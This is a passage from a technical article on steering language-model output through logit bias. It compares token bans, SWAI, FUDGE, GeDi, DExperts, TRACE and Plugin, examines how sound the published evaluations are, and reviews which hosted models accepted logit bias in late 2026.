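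The score of 28 comes from applying the crudest kind of ban to a very long list. Many of the patterns are phrases that begin with ordinary words, so banning their first tokens keeps the model from using those words anywhere. Paech and colleagues considered token banning unusable even at 2,000 patterns, but banning a dozen single-token words causes much less trouble. They did not test blocking the token that completes a phrase, which would have left the ordinary words available. A language model assigned their quality scores, and they ask for human raters to repeat the measurement.

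The sampler cut throughput by 69 percent with 1,000 patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long. With a large list, the software may back up hundreds of times in one response. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users need so many patterns. Part of the slowdown also occurs because the version they timed requests text in chunks and checks each chunk only once it is complete. As a faster alternative, they retrained Gemma on the sampler's corrections. This reduced the banned patterns by 83 to 92 percent and kept writing scores within about a point of the original, but unlike the sampler, it requires changing the model.

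By backing up, the sampler can also enforce bans that no list of tokens could express. It accepts regular expressions, templates that match many different strings, so it can catch sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" whatever X and Y are. On Qwen3-4B, a small model that overuses this pattern, it reduced the number of these sentences to zero.

### A small bias on half the candidates

Making a text simpler or more polite doesn't require any particular word to appear or disappear, so a ban is the wrong tool. The SWAI method of An and colleagues instead adds a small bias at every step. It takes the 100 tokens with the highest unsteered logits, ranks them by their scores in a table built from labelled text, and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the best scores. The model then samples as usual.

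Adding 1.5 to the logits of the favoured half multiplies its odds by about 4.5. If the two halves start out equally likely, the favoured half's probability rises to 0.82. At the experiments' temperature of 0.8, if the software adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, the effective bias is nearly 1.9 and the probability reaches 0.87.

The size of the bias is fixed, but the prefix determines which 100 tokens are candidates, and only candidates can receive the bias. Suppose the implausible tokens outside the candidate set hold 2 percent of the probability, and tokens with high scores in the table account for half the probability both inside and outside the set. A bias of 1.5 on every high-scoring token in the vocabulary would leave the implausible tokens' share at 2 percent, because it would boost both groups equally. Applying the bias only to high-scoring candidates would reduce that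 share to about 0.7 percent.

The software favours 50 tokens even when far fewer are related to the target. In the politeness tests, 28 to 36 percent of the favoured tokens were missing from the score table, so there was no evidence for or against them. In the reading level tests, 14 to 19 percent were missing. Tokens associated with the opposite of the target made up no more than 7 percent of the favoured tokens in any test.

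An and colleagues tested SWAI on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. For reading level, the models rewrote news articles in elementary, intermediate or advanced English. For politeness, they wrote polite, neutral or impolite requests in the style of Wikipedia editors. For toxicity, they continued web text in a toxic or harmless way. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified each text, and accuracy is the share of texts it placed in the intended class. The baselines included a plain instruction in the prompt and two older methods, GeDi and DExperts, which use trained auxiliary models to compute the bias.

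| Method | Reading level, 8B | Reading level, 1B | Politeness, 8B | Politeness, 1B | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 37.7% | 22.1% | 15.6% | 52.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 15.6% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 78.3% |

SWAI had the highest accuracy in every column, but its effect on fluency was mixed. On reading level with the larger model, its perplexity (lower is better) was 8.9, against 12.0 for prompting, but on politeness it was 25.9, against 18.6 for prompting and 15.6 for DExperts.

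SWAI's toxicity accuracy of 78.3 percent is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o judged only 38.5 percent of the texts meant to be toxic as toxic, though 97.6 percent of the texts it judged toxic were meant to be. All three figures fit a test of 300 texts in which 104 were meant to be toxic, and GPT-4o judged 40 of those and one of the other 196 toxic. A method that never wrote anything toxic would have scored 65 percent on that mix. Prompting almost never produced toxic text and scored 50.3 percent, but its figures fit an even mix, on which never writing toxic text scores 50 percent. SWAI would have scored about 69 percent on an even mix.

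### How fair the comparison was

Both Llama models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model given "rewrite this article for beginners" may continue with another instruction or a comment on the article. Unsurprisingly, prompting scored close to chance, which is one in three, on reading level. The experiment shows that SWAI can steer a model that barely responds to instructions. It doesn't show whether SWAI would work better than a simple request to a model that follows instructions, which is the choice most users face.

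DExperts also scored at chance on reading level with the larger model and below chance with the smaller one, although it did well on politeness. Its agreement statistic, which corrects accuracy for lucky guesses, was exactly zero for both models. That happens when the test targets only one reading level, or when GPT-4o judges every output to be at the same level whatever the target. In either case, SWAI's lead of almost 50 points is due more to a baseline that wasn't working than to any advantage of a fixed table over an auxiliary model.

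The politeness comparison is more informative, but the samples seem to be small. Every accuracy that An and colleagues give for GeDi and DExperts on reading level and politeness matches a whole number of texts out of 77 (53 of 77 is 68.8 percent, for example), and those for prompting all match whole numbers out of 97. With 77 texts, chance moves an accuracy by about five points in either direction. SWAI's lead of roughly eight points over DExperts on politeness could therefore be luck, but its lead of 20 points or more over prompting on the same task is too large to be explained that way.

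There is much stronger evidence that the score table does the steering. As mentioned earlier, shuffling the table's scores caused a loss of 28 to 46 points on reading level and 25 to 36 on politeness. An and colleagues also tried using the opposite class's table, such as the scores for advanced English when the target was elementary English. Accuracy on the elementary class fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent, far below chance, and swapping the polite and impolite tables caused a loss of about 50 points. A random disturbance of the probabilities would not push text in the opposite direction. Steered texts also contained more of the target class's most distinctive tokens than unsteered ones, but no more of the other classes' tokens.

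Human readers also recognised the reading levels, though less often than GPT-4o. Three graduate students, one of them in English literature, classified SWAI's texts and were right 78 percent of the time for elementary, 63 percent for intermediate and 73 percent for advanced. Their average was 71 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing and 84.5 percent for GPT-4o on the larger model's texts. The students' percentages are consistent with a sample of 17 texts per level. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 85.2 percent on the texts that GPT-4o had judged, so the two models' scores were closer to each other than to the students' average. The students saw no texts from the competing methods and did not rate politeness or toxicity.

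### Choosing the strength

An and colleagues tested four bias strengths on the reading-level task with the larger model. Accuracy was 64.7 percent at a bias of 1.0, peaked at 84.5 percent at 1.5, and declined at 2.0 and again at 2.5. They argue that biases above 1.5 override the model's ranking of the candidates, making the text less coherent until the judge can no longer identify the intended level.

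The paper concludes that the strength needs no delicate tuning, but lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 reduced reading-level accuracy by 20 points. The main reported accuracy is also the highest in this sweep, so the strength may have been chosen on the same texts used to measure that accuracy. The paper also uses 1.5 for politeness and toxicity but reports no sweep for either.

A strength that works for one method is a poor guide to the right strength for another. GPT-2 still wrote tolerable text when Pascual and colleagues added 10 to the log-probability of a keyword, while SWAI worked best at a strength below 2. The difference arises because SWAI's bias affects more of the probability. A keyword is improbable at most steps and stays improbable even after a large boost, whereas SWAI biases half of the top 100 candidates at every token, and these often hold a large part of the probability.

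For a single class of tokens, one can calculate a starting value by turning the odds formula around. To move the class from a probability P to a target P′, the bias should be

b = ln[P′ / (1 − P′)] − ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose hedging words such as "perhaps" and "might" make up 5 percent of a model's tokens and a user wants 1 percent. The formula gives a bias of −1.65, but it assumes that hedges are equally likely at every step, which is never quite true. If they instead have a probability of 0.5 at one step in ten and zero at the rest, a bias of −1.65 reduces them only to 1.6 percent, and reaching 1 percent takes a bias of −2.2. The practical approach is to generate some text with the calculated bias, count the hedges, check the text for damage and adjust the bias.

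A soft bias is usually better when the class contains words with legitimate uses, because the model can still use them where nothing else fits. A hard ban makes sense when even one appearance is unacceptable and the model has good alternatives. Banning " Paris" made GPT-3 give a wrong answer where it had given the right one, because it had no good alternative to that token.

### Where logit bias is available in late 2026

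Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can change its logits freely. Hosted models don't give users the same freedom, and the documentation for the newest ones is unclear about what changes they allow.

OpenAI offers logit bias through Chat Completions, the older of its two main interfaces. In October 2026, the interface's reference page, *Create chat completion*, still described the setting, with the usual range of −100 to 100. GPT-6 Astra is the first model on the page's list, but a note warns that support for settings can vary, particularly among newer reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. The note refers readers to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* for the exceptions, but the June 2026 version of that guide does not list them. When OpenAI updated its help article on logit bias in December 2026, it limited the instructions to "supported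 Chat Completions models" without naming any.

Related settings have clearer rules. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p (which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens) and log-probability requests unless they switch reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. The list of settings to remove does not include logit bias. That could mean the GPT-6 models accept it, or only that OpenAI left it out, and a developer would have to send a request to find out.

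Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, is more explicit. In July 2025, its page *Azure OpenAI reasoning models* listed logit bias among the settings that reasoning models did not support. Logit bias was still on that list in May 2026, when the page covered models up to GPT-5.5. Microsoft's general reference for the Azure interface still includes logit bias for chat and plain text completion, so Microsoft has not withdrawn the setting entirely.

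The safest hosted choices from OpenAI are therefore models that do not reason before answering. As of October 2026, OpenAI had not announced a shutdown date for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, although it had scheduled many models from the same period to shut down that month. The older Completions interface also accepts logit bias, but OpenAI lists only three models for it: GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Davinci-002 and Babbage-002.

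Even if GPT-6 Astra accepts a logit bias, its other restrictions make the bias awkward to use. Astra does not return log-probabilities, so a developer has to estimate how likely a token was before the bias by counting words in many responses. The Antislop sampler needs those probabilities to resample, so it cannot run on Astra. Astra can also use tools only through the newer Responses interface, which OpenAI recommends for new projects, but the instructions for logit bias cover only Chat Completions.

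OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 supplies a prompt that tells the model to avoid stock words and phrases, including "delve", "leverage" and "it's worth noting", and a number of sentence patterns, but it gives no figures on how well the prompt works. Paech and colleagues had warned a year earlier that such instructions have limited effect and can backfire, because naming a phrase may make the model more likely to use it. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so the warning may no longer hold for the best of them.

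## Making the bias depend on the text so far

A fixed bias pushes a word equally hard whether or not the word fits the context. A bias that changes with the prefix can avoid this, but it requires finding the right value at every step. Cohen and colleagues derive the ideal value and work out how closely a single fixed bias can approximate it.

### The ideal correction

Suppose a reward r gives every finished text a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is to earn a high reward without straying far from the original model, whose habits keep the text fluent. In symbols, one looks for the distribution q over whole texts that maximises

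E[r] − τ KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the original model's distribution and E[r] is the average reward under q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p and is zero when the two are equal. τ sets how strongly q is penalized for moving away from p. The solution multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

A model writes one token at a time, so this has to become a rule for the next token. To find the new probability of token v after some prefix, one adds up the new probabilities of all texts that begin with the prefix and v. Each term in the sum contains the original probability p(v | prefix). What remains is the average of e^(r/τ) over all the ways the original model could continue from there, which Cohen and colleagues call Z(prefix, v). The rule is then

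q(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) × Z(prefix, v)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Multiplying a probability by Z is the same as adding log Z to the logit. The ideal logit bias is therefore log Z(prefix, v), the log of the expected exponentiated reward if the model chooses v and then finishes the text without steering.

Z is easier to picture when the reward is zero for a text with the wanted property and minus infinity for a text without it. Then e^(r/τ) is 1 or 0, and Z is the chance that the finished text will have the property. If a model is halfway through a mathematics problem and its chance of a correct answer is 0.6 after "so" and 0.3 after "but", the ideal bias favours "so" by ln 2, or about 0.69. Sampling with this correction at every step gives the same distribution of texts as sampling from the original model and discarding those with wrong answers.

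Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real language model, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. Practical methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### When one fixed bias is enough

Adding the same number to every logit has no effect, so a fixed bias δ(v) is ideal whenever

log Z(prefix, v) = δ(v) + c(prefix)

With a fixed bias, the term c can vary from one prefix to the next, but the differences between tokens must stay the same. In the example, the lead of "so" over "but" would have to be 0.69 everywhere. That is still the ideal lead on a harder problem, where the chances of success are 0.10 and 0.05. But if the model has just made a mistake and "but" would introduce the correction, the chances might be 0.05 and 0.10, and the ideal lead would be −0.69.

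A bias that ignores the text so far is best suited to formatting and stopping habits, because ending the answer cleanly helps on almost any problem. It is poorly suited to the content of the answer, because the digit 7 can be right in one calculation and wrong in another.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on what a fixed bias gains when it meets the condition only approximately:

gain in average reward ≥ (V/R)(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R ε √(T/8)

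V is the variance of the reward among different answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If the model always solves a problem or always fails it, all its answers get the same reward, so that problem contributes nothing to V. R is the range of the reward. The factor in brackets rises from 0 towards 1 as τ falls and the steering favors high-reward answers more strongly. The second half of the formula is the penalty for using the same bias everywhere. ε is an upper bound on the distance between the fixed bias and the ideal correction, measured over the whole vocabulary at the worst prefix. T is the number of tokens, which matters because small errors accumulate over a long text.

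The conditions for the guarantee are very hard to meet. With a reward of 1 or 0, R is 1 and V is at most 0.25, so the first half of the formula cannot exceed 0.25. In a text of 1,024 tokens, √(T/8) is 11.3, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if ε is below 0.022. Z for any token would then have to stay within about 2 percent of the value assumed in the fixed bias at every prefix, which no real set of mathematics problems will satisfy. The formula is useful for showing what helps and what hurts, but it does not predict the size of any gain in practice. For instance, subtracting the raw length of an answer from the reward could raise R from 1 to 2,049, so Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the length by its maximum first. The theorem also does not cover the accuracy experiments, because it requires a bounded reward and they use the infinite penalty for wrong answers.

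### Learning a fixed bias from samples

Cohen and colleagues estimate the bias by having the model answer training problems many times. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model wrote 64 answers per problem, and the software picked 128 random positions in each. The token at each position gets a credit of e^(r/τ) divided by the probability the model had given it. The division compensates for common tokens appearing more often. A token's total credit, divided by the number of sampled positions, estimates its Z averaged over prefixes, and the log of that estimate is its bias. Estimates for rare tokens are noisy because a token that had a probability of 0.001 gets a credit of 1,000 when it appears in a correct answer. Adding a smoothing constant before taking the log pulls weakly supported values towards a common baseline.

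The method does not need the model's weights, but it does need the probability of each sampled token. It also produces a separate bias for every token in the vocabulary. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, while OpenAI's interface used to allow biases on at most 300. Neither requirement was an obstacle for Cohen and colleagues, who tested open-weight models on their own hardware.

The bias raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH from 30.30 to 33.14 percent, or 142 more correct answers out of 5,000. The 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2 to 28.9 percent, but the test had only 45 questions, and the model answered 13 correctly instead of 10. Random guessing among four options would give about 11. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was less clear. Cohen and colleagues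 also fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, training roughly ten million parameters. Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy, though on GPQA it beat the fixed bias by only one question.

They then trained a bias to shorten answers to MATH problems, choosing the shortest answers among settings that preserved accuracy on validation problems. The average lengths in tokens were:

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed bias | Fine-tuned |
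|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 315.8 | 299.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941.0 | 864.2 | 466.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018.1 | 1,017.6 | 275.9 |

The bias shortened answers by 5 percent on Gemma and 8 percent on Llama, and had almost no effect on Qwen. Qwen's answers averaged so close to the 1,024-token limit that nearly all of them must have been cut off.

The tokens affected by the accuracy bias help explain the gains. When Llama wrote with the bias, it used 137 tokens that the bias had made more likely and 5,602 that it had made less likely. The promoted tokens included the marker that ends a text, mathematical delimiters and "Final". The suppressed ones included " Question", " Lesson" and " Moreover", which tend to begin a new exercise or a longer explanation. The checker counted an answer as wrong if it could not extract it, so finishing cleanly could raise the score even if the mathematics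 did not improve. Some of the promoted tokens, such as "Ann" and "453", look like accidents of the data.

### Why similar tokens need different biases

In another experiment relevant to steering with token classes, Cohen and colleagues sorted Llama's vocabulary into 32 clusters of tokens with similar strings and gave every token in a cluster the same bias. The biased model stayed close to the unsteered one and got 11 GPQA questions right, one more than with no bias. They conclude that the useful information belongs to individual tokens and is lost in a coarse average.

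Averaging the biases of tokens that look almost identical can cancel out the effect, because such tokens can lead to different continuations. The bias for shorter answers, for example, promoted a single line break and suppressed a double one, which usually starts another paragraph. It also promoted "Use" and suppressed "Using", and promoted "Answer" with a leading space but suppressed it without one.

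This is a warning for anyone who builds a class by collecting words that resemble a keyword. It is not evidence against every shared bias, because the 32 clusters averaged about 4,000 tokens each, and the clustering ignored what the tokens did to the answers. The shared bias that An and colleagues used worked well on reading level. The success of a shared bias seems to depend on whether the tokens in the class affect the outcome in the same way.

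### FUDGE and the unfinished text

If the reward is all-or-nothing, the ideal correction is a probability, and a classifier can estimate it. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used this approach five years before Cohen and colleagues' derivation. For a property a, such as formality, Bayes' rule gives

P(v | prefix, a) ∝ P(v | prefix) × P(a | prefix, v)

The language model supplies the first factor, and a small classifier supplies the second. The classifier predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the property. To train it, Yang and Klein take every prefix of a labelled text and give it the label of the whole text. During generation, the classifier scores the text so far with each of the language model's 200 highest-ranked next tokens appended.

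Predicting the finished text lets the method prepare for a word before the word can appear. In one experiment, GPT-2 had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a second line that had ten syllables in the right metre, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. Given a line ending in "fear", it wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable so that "clear" could land on the tenth. With FUDGE it met all three requirements in 44 percent of 154 couplets, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned version and none for the unsteered model. (Shakespeare's own lines scored 45 percent, because the checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.)

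A second experiment compared FUDGE with a fixed bias. Both methods steered GPT-2 toward a topic, such as space or politics, using a list of topic words. The fixed bias added a constant to the logit of every word on the list. Human raters judged 49 percent of the fixed bias's texts to be on topic, compared with 75 percent of FUDGE's, and gave them an average fluency score of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for FUDGE. The fixed bias often made the model repeat the listed words, and it produced fewer related words from outside the list than no steering did. FUDGE's classifier estimated whether a listed word would appear later, so it could favour words that lead up to one. In a text about space, for example, the model wrote of a "mysterious ship" before mentioning Earth, although "ship" was not on the list.

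The effect was smaller in translation from informal Spanish into formal English. A separate classifier's average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Many of the changes only corrected capitals or punctuation. Rewriting the finished translations with a style-transfer model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.9, because the rewriting lost much of the original meaning.

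### GeDi and Bayes' rule

FUDGE has to run its classifier on each candidate token separately. *GeDi* (2020) scores the whole vocabulary at once by using a second language model as the classifier. This auxiliary model learns from labelled text and predicts the next token for a given class, for instance "polite" or "rude". Bayes' rule turns the predictions for the two classes into the probability that the text is polite if v comes next:

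P(polite | prefix, v) = P(polite | prefix) P(v | prefix, polite) / [P(polite | prefix) P(v | prefix, polite) + P(rude | prefix) P(v | prefix, rude)]

Suppose the prefix is equally likely to be polite or rude, and "thanks" has a probability of 0.02 in polite text and 0.005 in rude text. Adding "thanks" raises the probability that the text is polite to 0.8, while adding a token that is equally common in both classes leaves it at 0.5, so "thanks" is boosted by a factor of 1.6 relative to the neutral token. If the prefix already has a 0.9 probability of being polite, "thanks" raises it to 0.97 and the neutral token leaves it at 0.9, so the boost is only a factor of 1.08. The bias therefore weakens once the text is likely to have the desired property, whereas a fixed bias would stay equally strong.

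Language models trained only to predict text tend to classify it less well than dedicated classifiers, so GeDi's training adds a second objective that rewards correct classification. During generation, GeDi raises the class probability to a power ω to strengthen the steering. Bayes' rule corresponds to ω = 1, but the recommended setting for detoxification was 30, which steers much more strongly at the expense of the exact calculation.

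### DExperts, step by step

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the explicit classification. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the wanted property, the expert, and another on text with the opposite property, the anti-expert. At every step, both read the same prefix as the base model, and the software combines the three sets of logits:

z′ = z + α (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. Equivalently, the rule multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales. By Bayes' rule, the ratio P⁺/P⁻ measures how much the token changes the odds that the text has the wanted property. GeDi uses the probability of the property, which cannot exceed 1. Log-odds have no upper limit, so DExperts can keep favoring tokens that raise them even after the property is almost certain.

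The table shows one step for a prompt from Liu and colleagues, "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". It uses a vocabulary of four tokens, invented logits and α = 2, the value they used for toxicity.

| Token | z | Original probability | z⁺ | z⁻ | Bias | z′ | New probability | With the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2.0 | 0.505 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
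| his | 1.5 | 0.306 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 3.5 | 0.347 | 0.810 |
| the | 1.0 | 0.186 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.077 | 0.181 |
| thanks | −3.0 | 0.003 | −0.5 | −4.0 | +7.0 | 4.0 | 0.572 | 0 |

The anti-expert predicts a violent continuation and gives a higher probability to "her", while the expert gives a higher probability to "his", as in "his coat". The difference between them lowers the logit of "her" by 3 and raises that of "his" by 2. Neither word is toxic, so a bias based on a list of toxic words would not have changed either logit.

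In the last row, "thanks" gets a bias of +7 because it appears far more often in harmless comments than in toxic ones. This makes it the most probable continuation, even though "he grabbed thanks" is nonsense. DExperts prevents this by discarding unlikely tokens before it adds the bias. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose original probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Here those are "her", "his" and "the", whose probabilities total 0.997.

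Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored them. The table gives the probability that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Probability of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
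| No steering | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.334 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.248 |

The small experts have 124 million parameters and the base model has 774 million, yet they reduced toxicity as much as experts the size of the base model. The larger experts mainly improved fluency. The same approach cut the toxicity figure for GPT-3 Ada from 0.515 to 0.111, although OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

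The anti-expert was less useful on its own, particularly for sentiment. Liu and colleagues collected prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively and tried to make the continuations positive. With both auxiliary models, 36 percent became positive, compared with 4 percent with only a negative anti-expert and 27 percent with GeDi. Steering away from negative text does not necessarily produce positive text, since the result can be neutral.

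These results date from 2021 and concern short continuations by models that were small even then. In later tests by An and colleagues, GeDi and DExperts also performed worse than a fixed table of token scores, though the comparison was not entirely fair.

### TRACE and a simpler model of the future

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all need a new auxiliary model for each concept. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead uses a simpler copy of the language model, a hidden Markov model, for which the expected outcome can be computed exactly. This copy moves between a limited number of hidden states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. Fitting it requires a large sample of the language model's writing (ten million texts for Google's Gemma-2B), but the same copy then works for every concept.

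Each concept also needs a table that gives every token a weight w between 0 and 1. The product of the weights in a text approximates the probability that the text has the property, so insults get low weights if the property is harmlessness. Before generation starts, the software works backwards from the end of the text and computes, for every hidden state and position, the expected product of the weights still to come. During generation, it only has to keep track of which hidden states are likely. Apart from a constant, the bias for a token v is

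log w(v) + log E[product of later weights | prefix, v]

The first part is an ordinary fixed bias. The second part depends on the prefix and on what is likely to follow each candidate token. Suppose an insult has a weight of 0.1 and every other token has a weight of 1. In an angry exchange, an insult might follow "you" with a probability of 0.3 and "we" with a probability of 0.02. The expected weight of the following token is then 0.73 after "you" and 0.98 after "we". TRACE therefore raises the logit of "we" by about 0.3 relative to "you", although both words are harmless and a fixed table would give them the same bias.

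On GPT-2 Large, in the same kind of toxicity test that Liu and colleagues used, TRACE cut the probability of at least one toxic continuation to 0.026. Weng and colleagues list 0.128 for DExperts and 0.217 for GeDi, but those two figures are identical to the ones from 2021. The unsteered model scores 0.254 in their table and 0.520 in the 2021 table, so something in the measurement changed and the old results are not comparable with the new one. Relative to the unsteered model in each test, DExperts removed about 75 percent of the toxic cases and TRACE about 90 percent. TRACE may well be better, but the table makes its lead look larger than it is. DPO, a fine-tuning method that Weng and colleagues ran themselves, is a fairer comparison. It also reached 0.026 on GPT-2, but TRACE kept the text more varied.

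The table of weights ignores word order, so it gives "not stupid, just tired" the same score as "just stupid, not tired". Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity more accurately than such a table, but argue that calculating exactly over possible future text makes up for the lower accuracy. They also tested TRACE on 76 fictional and historical characters, learning each from about 300 questions and answers. A classifier scored its output higher than that of a plain instruction for most characters. But when asked how Thor would define freedom, the steered model used Thor's vocabulary to write about Loki, Odin and Norse gods in the third person, rather than speaking as Thor.

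A hidden Markov model gives only a crude prediction of what a language model will write. To address this, *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) makes the hidden Markov model depend on a neural network's encoding of the prefix. The paper changes only the part of the model that encodes the prefix, because generating a full set of new parameters for every context would take too much memory.

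### Training the correction directly

The weights in DExperts come from a formula that its users tune by hand. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, train the correction so that the combined system fits examples of the wanted text. Their method, Plugin, multiplies the base model's probability b for each token by the probability r from a smaller model:

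P′(v) = b(v) r(v) / Σ b(u) r(u)

Multiplying the base model's probability for token v by the small model's factor r(v) adds log r(v) to the token's logit. Training keeps the base model frozen and adjusts the small model's parameters so that the product predicts the examples. The small model therefore learns to correct what the base model gets wrong instead of learning to write the whole text alone.

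Hiranandani and colleagues derive this form by treating the base model's predictions as labels that contain errors. A full correction would be a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about ten billion entries, far too many to learn from a small dataset. They keep only the diagonal, which leaves one factor per token, and let the small model recompute those factors at each step. As a result, the correction can substitute one word for another only by raising the probability of the replacement and lowering that of the original.

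They tested Plugin on four writing tasks, including descriptions of restaurants and Adidas products. The table gives BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model.

| Task | No adaptation | Three examples in the prompt | Small model alone | Average of the two models | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions (E2E) | 0.323 | 0.353 | 0.245 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
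| Facts into text (Web NLG) | 0.145 | 0.203 | 0.128 | 0.192 | 0.254 |
| Sentences from given words (CommonGen) | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.179 | 0.267 |
| Adidas products | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.061 |

Multiplying the probabilities worked better than averaging them on every task. With a product, either model can block a token by giving it a very low probability, whereas with an average, a token remains likely if either model gives it a high probability. On the Adidas descriptions, however, the small model alone achieved most of the gain, and the remaining difference is within the variation between runs. Multiplication helps only if the base model contributes something useful. With the much weaker GPT-2 Medium as the base model, the small model alone beat Plugin on restaurant descriptions, 0.238 to 0.186.

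Other methods obtain the contrast without training a new pair of experts for each concept. *PreAdD* (2023) runs the base model with and without an extra instruction in front of the prompt, then amplifies or reverses the difference between the two sets of logits. To avoid toxic text, one adds an instruction that encourages toxicity and reverses the difference. This needs no training data, and it improves as the base model gets better at following instructions. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model and add the difference between its tuned and untuned logits to those of a larger model, so that the larger model behaves as if it had been fine-tuned too.

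### What an auxiliary model costs

A fixed bias adds almost nothing to the running time. In the 2021 measurements, GeDi took 2.9 times as long as the unsteered model, and DExperts took 2.0 to 3.6 times as long, depending on the size of the experts. The main method of *Plug and Play Language Models*, which changes the base model's internal state at every step, took about 270 times as long. Weng and colleagues put TRACE at 1.1 times the unsteered model's time for a single text. Small experts should add proportionally less time as the base model grows, since they can stay the same size.

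Data and training time differ even more. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the DExperts models on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million harmless comments. Training the two large models took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. But a pair trained for three minutes on only about 650 comments each still lowered toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. For sentiment, fewer than 5,000 film reviews per side were enough. Yang and Klein sampled ten million texts from GPT-2 for their poetry and topic classifiers. Fitting TRACE's weights for a new concept takes about ten seconds, not counting the one-time work of sampling the language model and fitting the hidden Markov model.

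An auxiliary model's errors also affect the text, and α multiplies them along with the useful signal. The positive sentiment expert was trained on film reviews and, when used alone, tended to turn every text towards films. Subtracting an anti-expert trained on the same kind of reviews removes much of this, because both models make words about films more likely and the shared effect cancels out. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues used harmless comments from the same collection as the toxic ones. The cancellation fails if the two sets of training data differ in topic as well as in the wanted property. Errors in the labels do not cancel either, and toxicity labels are known to be less reliable for text by or about minorities.

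Steering with even an accurate auxiliary model may change the text's meaning. In an early trial, Liu and colleagues used their sentiment experts to rewrite sentences. A review that praised the food but complained of rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", and a sentence describing oat milk as good for the environment was changed to describe it as toxic and bad for the environment. The base model had the original sentence as input, but the experts received only the rewritten part, so their correction did not favour keeping the original facts.

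The auxiliary model usually has to share the base model's vocabulary because the software combines their scores token by token. Switching to a base model with a different tokenizer therefore means retraining the auxiliary model or finding a way to translate between vocabularies. For hosted models, a logit bias set through an interface such as OpenAI's stays the same for the whole request, so changing it with the prefix would take a new request for every token. Plugin and DExperts also need the base model's probabilities at each step, so Hiranandani and colleagues urge companies to publish them. GPT-6 Astra returns no probabilities, so a developer can give it a context-dependent instruction but can't apply a context-dependent bias of this kind.

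## Why step-by-step bans distort the text, and how sampling can correct it

Masking bans a token by removing it at each step and letting the model continue from what it has already written. Someone who bans a word may instead want the texts the model would have written without it. Conditioning produces these by drawing whole texts from the unsteered model and keeping only those that lack the word. The two procedures can give very different results.

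Suppose a story can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to the banned word 90 percent of the time. Opening B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to it 10 percent of the time. Masking has no effect until the banned word comes up, so A keeps its probability of 0.6. Of 100 unsteered stories, 60 open with A, and 6 of those avoid the word, while 40 open with B, and 36 of those avoid it. Six of the 42 acceptable stories open with A, so conditioning on avoiding the word gives A a probability of about 0.14 and B about 0.86. The log Z correction from the previous section has the same effect, favouring B by ln 9, or about 2.2, before the banned word can appear.

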